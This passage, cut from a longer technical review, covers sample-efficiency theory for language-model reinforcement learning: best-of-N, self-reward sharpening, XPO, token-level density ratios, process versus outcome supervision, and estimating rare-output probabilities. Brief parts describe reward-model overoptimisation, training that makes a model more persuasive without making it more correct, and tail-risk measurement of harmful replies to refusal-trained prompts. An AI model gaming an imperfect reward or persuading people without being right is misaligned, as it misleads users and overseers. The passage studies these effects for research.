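The proof assumes that the policy class Π contains a model that reproduces the best-of-N distribution. This assumption fails in one construction with two-token responses, where the base model has a unique most likely response but no model in the class gives that response a probability above one half.

They also prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on what any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problems. An algorithm that draws the same number of responses for every prompt and scores only those needs at least on the order of C_base · log|Π| / ε² draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Fine-tuning on the best of N is therefore nearly optimal for constant δ.

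An algorithm can do better by varying the number of draws, stopping once that number multiplied by the probability of the most likely response drawn so far reaches log(2/δ). At δ = 0.1, it stops after 10 draws if that response has a probability of 30%, and after 3,000 if it has a probability of 0.1%. Any more likely response would almost certainly have appeared by then. This reduces the factor of 1/ε² in the number of draws required to 1/ε, which a second lower bound shows can't be improved, but that factor is still multiplied by the coverage.

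### How exploration avoids the coverage requirement

The second method puts the self-reward into the penalised objective of RLHF, with the base model as the reference. By the closed form, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies such power distributions as a link between sampling methods and training methods. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 11, so a response with a probability of 20% becomes about 24 times as likely as one with a probability of 15%.

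In the offline version, the base model writes two responses to each prompt. The algorithm fits the policy so that the difference between their DPO-style implied rewards matches the difference between their log-probabilities. Its sample bound is of order

C_conc / (γ²δ²ε²)

with logarithmic factors left out. C_conc here is a limit on the average density ratio of every policy in the class to the base model, and it is at least C_base. The margin γ means that y* must be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other response. If the runner-up is only 1% less likely, the policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while writing the wrong response, and the factor 1/γ² is about 10,000. Best-of-N sampling needs no margin, because it compares the two scores directly.

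The online version adapts XPO. Instead of asking a person to judge each pair of responses, the algorithm computes the base model's log-probability for both. Its bound is of order

SEC · log|Π| / (γ²δ²ε²)

and C_base does not appear. SEC, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, measures how often a policy's implied rewards can be wrong on new responses after fitting the earlier ones. Coverability limits it from above.

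The lower bound does not rule this out, because it applies to algorithms that score only responses sampled from the base model. XPO also scores responses generated by the trained policy. Once another policy has generated a response, scoring it takes one calculation, no matter how rarely the base model would generate it. Being able to score these responses would not be enough on its own, and Huang and colleagues expect the dependence on C_base to remain in the worst case. The policy class must also have a structure that lets the scores of some responses predict the scores of others.

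The theorem therefore needs several assumptions:

- The margin condition holds on every prompt.
- The policy class contains the power distribution for a β of about γ / (2 log|𝒴|), where |𝒴| is the number of possible responses.
- The base model's log-probabilities lie within a range R_max.
- The algorithm minimises its loss exactly in every round.

The full statement also multiplies the bound by R_max² · log²(|𝒴|/δ). Some response has probability at most 1/|𝒴|, so R_max is at least log|𝒴|. For ten-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000, the extra factor is more than 100 million. This factor grows polynomially rather than exponentially with response length, but the guarantee is far from practical.

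Huang and colleagues illustrate XPO's advantage over best-of-N with an example in which the responses are points on a sphere in d dimensions. The number of responses grows exponentially with d, and the base model slightly prefers those close to y*. No response is more than about 7.4 times as likely as any other, so best-of-N needs exponentially many draws to find y*. XPO needs only polynomially many in d, because the log-probabilities are linear in the d coordinates.

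However, the example doesn't show that exploration is necessary. Since the scores are exact, the offline method could find the preferred direction from about d suitably varied pairs, even though its general bound is exponential here. The improvement comes from using the structure of the scores, which best-of-N sampling ignores.

### Experiments with self-reward

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with seven models, including Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The six tasks were GSM8K (primary-school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions), and college biology, physics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They used up to 256 questions per task, sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most likely one.

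In all 42 combinations, this was more accurate than drawing a single response. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that improved, but some combinations got worse. Most of the gain came within the first 10 to 20 draws.

Some failures have clear explanations. If the model was poor at the task, its log-probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The method could also favour short responses, which have higher probabilities because they contain fewer tokens. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on GSM8K because the short responses it favoured left out the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the length, or taking a majority vote among the final answers, generally gave larger gains.

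For most questions, at least one of the 50 responses had the correct answer. This means little on the true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks, because 50 random guesses would almost always include the correct answer.

The training experiments used only fine-tuning on the best of 50 responses. Compared with greedy decoding from the base model, accuracy rose as follows:

| Model | Task | Relative change in accuracy |
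|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | +19.2% (± 2.4) |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA | +12.5% (± 1.1) |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | +1.8% (± 0.6) |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | +8.9% (± 5.6) |

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations on which best-of-N had worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run. Phi-3.5-Mini did not fully match best-of-50 sampling from its base model. If responses are long, fifty samples will rarely include the single most likely one, so the experiments mainly support the assumption that likelier responses tend to be better and do not test the exploration result.

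### From self-reward to human preferences

A self-reward can only help if the responses that a model assigns high probability to are also good. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an exact condition for answers that are either right or wrong. A small increase in the exponent raises accuracy if correct responses have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones under the current distribution, and lowers accuracy if their average is lower.

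Suppose a model gives a common misconception 50% of the time, the correct answer 30% and some other wrong answer 20%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises the misconception to 66% and lowers the correct answer to 24%. A reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, with β = 0.5, would instead raise the correct answer to 76%. Human judgments can supply that reward because they contain information about which answer is correct that is missing from the model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues note that training with external feedback typically works better than training without it.

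Repeated rounds of self-rewarding training don't change this. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a bound in which the influence of the initial coverage decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Poor initial coverage therefore matters less with each round for reaching the response with the highest self-reward, but if that response is wrong, the model becomes more consistently wrong.

The best-of-N argument carries over to preference tuning because the calculation doesn't depend on where the scores come from. C_base/ε draws are enough for any reward that the algorithm can compute exactly. But poor coverage has a different cause in preference tuning than in sharpening. In sharpening, y* is by definition the base model's most likely response, so coverage is poor only if the model spreads its probability over so many responses that none is likely. In preference tuning, the best response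 can be a million times less likely than an ordinary one. Sharpening would make such a response even rarer. At β = 1, for example, a probability of one in a million falls to about one in a trillion if a single ordinary response has nearly all the rest.

The exploration result carries over less well to preference tuning, which has no exact score for new responses, only human judgments or a reward model's estimates. In sharpening, the base model can score any response exactly with little compute, so the algorithm can fit reward differences directly and avoid the factor exponential in the reward range that XPO has with comparisons.

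### When more samples make the result worse

With an imperfect reward model, drawing more responses can lower the quality of the one that best-of-N keeps. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this for a reward model whose mean squared error on the base model's responses is ε_RM². For rewards between 0 and 1, the kept response falls short of a comparison policy π by at most about

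C^π / N + √(N · ε_RM²)

with constants and logarithms left out. C^π is the average density ratio of π to the base model. The first term falls with N because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it was under the base model, so errors on rare responses count up to N times as much.

If C^π is 27 and ε_RM is 0.001, both terms equal 0.03 at 900 draws. At 100,000 draws, the first term is negligible but the second is 0.32. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is real for some reward models, not just the result of a loose bound.

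They propose a pessimistic alternative that applies a chi-squared penalty while sampling. It draws N responses, uses their scores to set a threshold, and accepts a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The shortfall is at most of order √(C^π · ε_RM²), which is the best possible up to a constant. In the example, this is about 0.005. Drawing more responses does not weaken the guarantee, but the best penalty weight depends on C^π and ε_RM, which are usually unknown.

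Rejection sampling also needs fewer draws with the chi-squared penalty. It takes on the order of 1/β draws, up to logarithmic factors, while sampling from the KL-penalised optimum can take on the order of exp(1/β).

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 responses per GSM8K question from Phi-3-Mini and used four reward models to select among them. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model.

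| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method helped most with the weakest reward model, and several of the other differences are within the margin of error. Its penalty weight was also tuned, which gave it an advantage. The theory predicts a small difference on this kind of task because, when answers are either right or wrong, the optimal policy's largest and average density ratios are equal. Best-of-N is then nearly optimal if N is well chosen.

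For preference tuning, the error term limits how far a developer can replace human labels with more samples from the model. A reward model can be completely wrong about a set of responses that the base model produces one time in a million, and still have a mean squared error of only one in a million on the base model's output. Human labels on ordinary responses may not reveal the mistake, but best-of-N with a million draws would often select a response that the reward model has badly overrated.

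## Long responses: how density ratios multiply token by token

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so differences too small to notice at any single token can become very large over the whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The density ratio is therefore a product as well:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = product over h = 1, …, H of π(a_h | x, a_1, …, a_{h−1}) / π_ref(a_h | x, a_1, …, a_{h−1})

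Here a_h is the token at position h and H is the response length. If every factor is 1.01, a 1,000-token response has a density ratio of about 21,000. If every factor is 1.05, the ratio is about 10²¹.

KL divergence adds up over tokens, while density ratios multiply, so a response can again have a huge ratio even when the KL penalty is small. Suppose the reference model picks between two tokens with equal probability at every position, and the trained policy picks the first one 52.5% of the time. A 1,000-token response made up entirely of first tokens has a ratio of about 10²¹, but neither model will ever write it. The KL divergence over 1,000 tokens is only 1.25, and a typical response from the trained policy has a ratio of about 3.5.

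Now suppose that the reference model gives the right token a probability of 95.2% at every position, and the trained policy always picks it. Each factor is again 1.05, but this time the trained policy writes the response with the huge ratio every time. The KL divergence is 49, and seeing this response in samples from the reference model would take about 10²¹ draws. (Length also affects coverage in pretraining, where *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that a standard training method can cover long sequences poorly.)

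### Which ratios grow with length

The largest ratio over a policy class, C_conc, can grow exponentially with length. If the class contains policies that raise any token's probability by up to 5%, C_conc can reach 10²¹ at 1,000 tokens and 10⁴² at 2,000. XPO's guarantee is less sensitive to this growth because it is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio (through V_max), which only doubles when the length doubles. The guarantee also depends on coverability, which Xie and colleagues show is at most the vocabulary size to the power H.

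The optimal penalised policy is different, because the exp(R/β) limit applies to the whole response, however long it is. The reason becomes clearer if we follow the policy token by token. For any prefix (the prompt plus the tokens so far), define

V(prefix) = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of the prefix)

This is the highest penalised reward that any policy can expect from that point on. It always lies between 0 and R, and for a complete response it is simply the reward. In the equations of Foster and colleagues, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by

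exp([V after the token − V before the token] / β)

When we multiply these factors over the response, every intermediate value cancels. This leaves only the difference between the final reward and the value at the prompt, which is at most R.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit of about 22,000 on a response's density ratio allows an average factor per token of about 1.01 over 1,000 tokens, but only 1.001 over 10,000. Most of the ratio can also come from a few decisive tokens, with the optimal policy matching the reference model on the rest.

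The limit doesn't make long responses easier to reach. In the example with a 95.2% chance of the right token, the optimal policy produces the 1,000-token response more than half the time only if β is below about 0.02. For 10,000 tokens, β must be below about 0.002. If β stays fixed as the response gets longer, the optimal policy's probability of producing it eventually falls toward zero, which keeps the density ratio bounded.

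Density ratios can stay small even for long responses. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, which is at most one divided by their total probability under the reference model. For a problem the reference model solves half the time, that factor is at most 2, whether the solutions have 50 tokens or 5,000.

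### Why treating each token as an action is not enough

Treating each token as a separate action doesn't remove the exponential growth, even though a typical vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. The state is the prefix, so at the last token the joint probability of the state and action is the probability of the whole response.

In other problems, separate paths can lead to the same state. Suppose a player chooses left or right 20 times, and the state records only the step and the number of left turns so far. There are about a million paths, but at most 40 combinations of state and action at any step, so state-action coverability is at most 40. Two different texts never lead to the same state, even if they express the same partial argument. Xie and colleagues note that, for language models, coverability is therefore the same over state-action pairs as over whole responses. *Taming Imperfect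 Process Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point about the coverage of a given model, and adds that both versions will typically be impractically large.

What can help is to measure coverage after the prefix has already been reached. Token-level coverage is

C_cond = largest value of π*(a_h | prefix) / π_ref(a_h | prefix), over all prefixes and next tokens

C_ref, by contrast, measures coverage over the whole sequence. Foster and colleagues point out that C_ref can be at least 2^H even when C_cond is at most 2. Because C_ref cannot exceed exp(R/β), this is possible only for short responses or small β. With R = 1, H can be at most 14 at β = 0.1 and 144 at β = 0.01.

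An action can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof. With tokens as actions, a uniform reference model would keep C_cond below the vocabulary size. There are far too many possible lemmas for a uniform model to help, so the reference model has to give useful next lemmas a reasonable probability.

### A problem with 20 steps

Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. The reference model picks evenly among the ten, and a response earns a reward of 1 only if all 20 steps are right. The reference model solves the problem with probability 10⁻²⁰. At β = 0.02, the optimal penalised policy solves it 98% of the time, so C_ref is about 10²⁰, but C_cond is 10.

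If feedback shows only whether the whole solution is right, the developer has to sample 10²⁰ complete responses from the reference model, on average, to get a correct one. At a billion responses per second, that takes about 3,000 years. If a checker instead judges every step, the developer can keep the correct prefix and redraw only the next step, which takes ten draws per step on average, or 200 in total.

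A flawed checker still helps, but its errors compound. The table assumes that the checker accepts every correct step and some fraction of the wrong ones, and that the developer starts over whenever a finished solution turns out to be wrong.

| Share of wrong steps accepted | Chance that a finished solution is right | Average number of steps drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 200 |
| 1% | 18% | 1,000 |
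| 10% | 1 in 380,000 | 40 million |
| 50% | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Going back a few steps instead of starting again could save some of these draws, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies such backtracking.

### Learning values by returning to prefixes

Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm can exploit good token-level coverage even when it gets feedback only on complete responses. Their algorithm, MTSS (multi-turn spanner sampling), estimates the value of a prefix by completing it many times. With a language model, returning to a prefix only requires feeding the prompt and the partial response back in. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work on general reinforcement learning problems with linear value functions and a clear gap between the best action and the rest. Such problems can be intractable for a learner that always has to start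 from the beginning, but not for one that can return to earlier states.

MTSS keeps a set of informative prefixes for each position in the response. Each round goes as follows.

1. Working back from the last step to the first, the algorithm completes each stored prefix many times with its current policy and records the reward minus the penalty. It does the same with a fixed "anchor" action in place of the prefix's last step. It then fits the differences with a linear function of d known features.
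2. The fitted function defines a new policy, which reweights the reference model's probabilities for the next step. The algorithm samples from this policy by drawing steps from the reference model and rejecting some of them. It disregards the estimated value of any step whose features are too unfamiliar.
3. Starting from the stored prefixes, the algorithm generates new ones. At each position, it stores the prefix with the least familiar features.

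Since there are only d features, unfamiliar prefixes eventually run out, and the proof gives an upper bound of about d·H² rounds for this, up to logarithmic factors. The number of labels is polynomial in d, H, 1/β, 1/ε and a bound B on the size of the fitted weights. The number of draws is polynomial in the number of labels and C_cond, instead of C_ref.

The theorem assumes that the difference in value between any two next steps is a linear function of the features. In other words, it assumes that retraining only the network's last layer could produce the optimal policy. Foster and colleagues use two-token responses to show that a reward linear in the features does not guarantee this. In their example, only the response B followed by A earns an extra reward, and the optimal policy produces it, say, 99% of the time. But A and B have identical features as first tokens, so any policy of the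 assumed form must give them equal probability and can produce the rewarded response at most half the time.

The same reasoning applies to the 20-step problem. At β = 0.02, V is about 0.125 after a right first step and 0 after a wrong one. A linear function can reproduce that difference only if the right step has different features from the wrong ones. The assumption therefore provides some information about partial progress, though less than a checker would. The algorithm doesn't need to know which features indicate progress, because it stores unfamiliar prefixes and learns their values later. If all right prefixes share one unusual feature, about ten draws per step are enough to find the next right prefix.

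Estimating values from the last step backwards lets errors at later steps distort the estimates for earlier ones, and over many steps these errors can compound exponentially. The KL penalty prevents this because it makes the loss from a small error proportional to the error's square, which is also why it allows fast learning rates. This part of the proof requires ε to be at most β²/4, which is 0.0001 at β = 0.02.

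Foster and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept. In the 20-step problem with d = 5 and B = 1, the settings in their proof require more than 10¹⁵ draws from the reference model to sample a single step. A full run would take far more sampling than the 10²⁰ responses that blind sampling needs. The algorithm has an advantage only on longer problems, because the sampling it needs grows polynomially with the number of steps H, while blind sampling grows as 10^H. The result suggests that learning need not require exponential sampling when whole responses are poorly covered, but developers can't use the algorithm in its current form.

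### When nobody can recognise partial progress

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes process supervision, which gives a reward for each step, from outcome supervision, which gives only the total reward for the complete response. It treats the preferences between complete responses used in ordinary RLHF as an extension of outcome supervision.

Feedback on complete responses can contain information about individual steps. Suppose the reward in the 20-step problem were the share of right steps, and the learner saw only this total. Each right step would raise the total by 0.05, regardless of the other steps. In 1,000 responses from the reference model, each option appears about 100 times at each step, which is enough to identify all 20 right options at once from their average totals. The learner wouldn't need to return to prefixes. For offline learning, *When Does Trajectory-Level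 Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves that seeing only the sum of the step rewards weakens the guarantee by just one factor of H.

The same paper proves that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, at least on the order of 2^H, when the feedback shows only whether every step succeeded. This holds even if the data cover each state and action well. The paper notes that reward modelling for mathematics effectively has this all-or-nothing form, since one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

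If the features of the 20-step problem do not distinguish right steps from wrong ones either, returning to prefixes is useless. A prefix with one right step leads to a correct solution with probability 10⁻¹⁹, and a prefix with a wrong step never does, so no feasible number of completions will show the difference. It becomes visible only near the end, for example after 17 right steps, when one completion in 1,000 succeeds, but the learner cannot identify which prefixes have got that far.

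Active exploration doesn't help here, because each failure rules out only one response in 10²⁰. It therefore needs as many labels as samples. A developer could make the value function linear by giving every possible response its own feature, but d would then be about 10²⁰ and the guarantee would be useless.

Theory for online learning depends on similar assumptions. According to *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, learning from outcomes is almost as efficient as learning from step rewards if coverability is low. If the learner can rely only on structural assumptions about the value functions, some problems take exponentially many episodes in d to learn from outcomes, but not from step rewards. In the 20-step problem with no restriction on the policy class, coverability is 10²⁰, so the efficiency result does not apply.

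Human comparisons can reveal partial progress if labellers prefer a failed solution with five right steps to one with four. Developers can also reward separate segments of a response, as *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) does by comparing them with a reference solution. But if labellers can't tell which failed attempt got further, their preferences may reflect style or confidence. Training would then make the model more persuasive without bringing it closer to a solution.

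## Estimating how likely a base model is to produce a behaviour

The resource requirements in the previous sections depend on how likely the base model is to produce a good response. The theory treats that probability as given, but in practice a developer has to estimate it. The obvious way is to sample from the base model before training and count the successes. For rare behaviours this takes too many samples, so several groups have adapted methods from statistics and physics that need fewer.

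### Pass@k

If each response to a problem is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent responses is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a benchmark, pass@k is the average over its problems. One could estimate it by drawing k responses to each problem and checking whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n, count the correct responses, c, and calculate

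1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct response. This estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average.

Substituting c/n for p in the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. With one correct response out of 200, the substitution gives a pass@100 of 39%, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

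Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write Python, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. On one of the problems, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.005, so at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 39% of the time.

These probabilities depend on how the model is sampled. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more random sampling produces more varied programs. They also used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, in this case those making up roughly the last 5% of the probability. A response that contains a discarded token cannot be sampled, even though its probability under the model is positive. An estimate meant to predict the results of reinforcement learning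 should therefore use the same sampling settings as the training.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 responses per problem. They define "coverage" as the share of problems with at least one correct response, so it rises with the number of samples. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, coverage on competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one response to 7.1% with 10,000. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, it rose from 82.9% with 100 responses to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a reward model raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best, so these methods mostly failed to pick out the correct answers that the extra samples added.

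Brown and colleagues model the share of problems solved with k samples as exp(a·k^b), with negative constants a and b fitted to each model and task. The curves often look almost straight when k is on a logarithmic scale. For a single problem, pass@k climbs from 10% to 90% as k grows about 22-fold. The share of problems solved rises more slowly because it averages over problems of very different difficulty. If the success probabilities are one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on, each tenfold increase in k solves roughly one more problem.

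### What a run of failures shows

All eight models in the Pythia family failed every one of the competitive programming problems, with 10,000 attempts at each. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 failures, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore 0.0003. The true value could be 0.0002 or 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters because a training run may sample far more than an evaluation does. At p = 0.0002, 100,000 attempts at the problem would produce about 20 correct responses.

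Failures on different problems can be combined. If 10,000 samples on each of 100 problems all fail, the sum of the problems' success probabilities is at most 0.0003 with the same confidence, so their average is at most three in a million.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests that models are trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

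Another model judged whether each response was harmful. When harmful responses are this rare, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged response even if the tested model never produced a harmful one.

### One wording or any wording

A developer can compute the probability of one exact response with a single pass through the model, however small that probability is. But the developer usually wants the probability of a behaviour, such as solving a problem, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that show it. Suppose a solution contains 30 places where either of two phrasings is equally natural. The solution then has about a billion versions, and a model that writes it half the time gives each version a probability of about one in two billion. The probability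 of one such response is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, and is often far below it.

Chen and colleagues used unit tests instead of comparing programs with a reference solution, because two programs can do the same thing with very different code. The text-similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs also overlapped considerably.

A loose definition of the behaviour makes the estimate too high. On MATH, Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer, so lucky guesses counted as solutions. Such guesses probably explain part of why Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from solving 0.27% of the problems with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

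### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by sampling from a different model, q, that shows the behaviour more often. It corrects for the change by weighting each response by a density ratio:

p = average of [π_base(y | x) / q(y | x)] × 1[y shows the behaviour], over responses from q

The factor 1[…] is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the base model shows the behaviour once in a million responses and q shows it half the time, with the same mix of wordings. Each response that shows the behaviour then has a weight of two in a million, and 1,000 draws from q are enough to estimate p to within about 3%. Sampling directly from the base model would take about a billion draws to reach the same precision.

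The method can fail without any visible sign. If half of the base model's successes use a wording that q produces only once in a billion draws, an estimate from 1,000 draws will almost certainly be about half the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the missing wording would get a weight of 500 on the rare occasions when it appeared. Long responses make the problem worse because density ratios multiply across tokens.

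Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing q with the original model, or by using q for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest, so that the ratios for the remaining tokens are exactly 1. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary draws, which contain only about one hit when p is one in 10,000, so the comparison doesn't establish accuracy for much rarer behaviours.

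Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study a harmless example, how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. They reweight the model's distribution by the exponential of a reading-difficulty score, which gives the closed form of the optimal penalised policy with the score as the reward. They sample from this distribution without training a model to produce it. Their algorithm repeatedly cuts a story at some point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that yields the right distribution in the long run. This works best if the score rises gradually on the way to the rare behaviour. A score that shows only success or failure gives the algorithm no guidance until it finds a success, and reinforcement learning has the same difficulty.

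### Extrapolation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that need no example of the rare output. The task was to estimate how often a small transformer would rank a particular next token highest across random prompts of a given kind, such as strings of Python tokens. They found the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion prompts, and selected tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

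The importance sampling methods search for prompts that lead to the token. The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations just before the output. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the token, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This gives n² artificial activations from n prompts, and QLD counts how many would produce the token.

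Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies, because many raw estimates were zero and the error measure is undefined at zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer wouldn't have those frequencies. In their retest without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method reaches the rare event in stages. For example, six stages that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. QLD still did better on measures that penalise underestimates heavily.

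Extrapolation can estimate the probability of an output even when search cannot find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to prevent anyone from finding an input for a chosen output. The probability of any output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. In reinforcement learning, a developer could use such an estimate to judge how rare a response is, but it would not provide a copy of the response to train on. These experiments also dealt with only a single output token chosen without randomness, so they do not show how the methods perform on long responses.

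In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a behaviour separately for each of several hundred prompts, and use the highest values to forecast how high the probability will get among many more prompts. Under a standard assumption about extreme values, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of prompts. For example, if it falls from 20 among 100 prompts to 10 among 1,000, it should halve again with each further tenfold increase, to 5 among 10,000 and 2.5 among 100,000. The highest probability would then rise from two in a billion among 100 prompts to about 8% among 100,000.

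Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. These tests measured the probability of one exact response. A smaller test allowed for different wordings by sampling whole responses and checking for a keyword. Its average error was a factor of about 1.5, though the probabilities were also larger. Each forecast relies on the ten highest probabilities in the initial sample and assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution.

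The most favourable prompts matter for training because they supply the first successes. An average over prompts, or an estimate from a single prompt, may miss them. Angell and colleagues found that even innocuous rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a behaviour by several orders of magnitude.

### Counting successful groups

Whether an estimated p is high enough for learning depends partly on the algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of N responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and some versions also divide this by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a group with one success and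 three failures has advantages of 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure, before any division. If all four responses fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how many successful groups a model needs. They built a puzzle world in which, for example, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the rule has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. After two failures with the key, the chance that the rule has changed is 57%, so the hammer is the better choice.

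They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out games. They controlled how often this switch appeared in the games by choosing how the players behaved. Among decisions made after two failures, its frequency ranged from one in 23 to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, usually for 102,400 attempts.

Before training, they calculated for each problem the probability p that a single attempt would switch tools and win. Ordinary sampling would rarely have found a switch, so they computed its exact probability at each decision and sampled only the rest of the game. The expected number of successful groups is

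D = sum over groups of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The table compares two group sizes for 5,120 attempts, assuming that p is the same for every problem.

| p | N | Number of groups | Chance that a group succeeds | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 1,280 | 7.8% | 99 |
| 0.02 | 256 | 20 | 99.4% | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 1,280 | 0.04% | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 256 | 20 | 2.5% | 0.51 |

At p = 0.02, both choices produce about 102 successful attempts, but in large groups most of these are repeats within a group. When p is far below 1/N, group size hardly matters and D is approximately the expected number of successful attempts.

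Across 400 training runs, D predicted which ones learned to switch. The odds were even at about 35 expected successful groups, one in ten at about 10, and nine in ten at about 80. The fitted curve is

P(learning) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D))

With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The larger groups allowed only 400 problems. The rule had changed in about 20 of these, so no more than about 20 groups could succeed. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of runs that learned from 1 to all 10.

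When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions, no run learned it with the usual budget. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the curve predicts 15.1. This match is weaker evidence for the curve than a match on new runs would be, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues appear to have included these 20 runs among the 400 they used to fit the curve. Chance alone would also move the number by about two. The result does show that the earlier runs failed because they had too few samples, rather than because of an absolute limit. If the same threshold applied to a response with a probability of one in a million, training would need about 35 million attempts.

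There is little reason to expect exactly the same threshold in other settings. The models had at most 85 million parameters and used a vocabulary of 108 words. Lower learning rates doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. Successes also make later successes more likely, so the count estimated from the base model is too low when problems repeat. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the test with Olmo-3-7B, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough.

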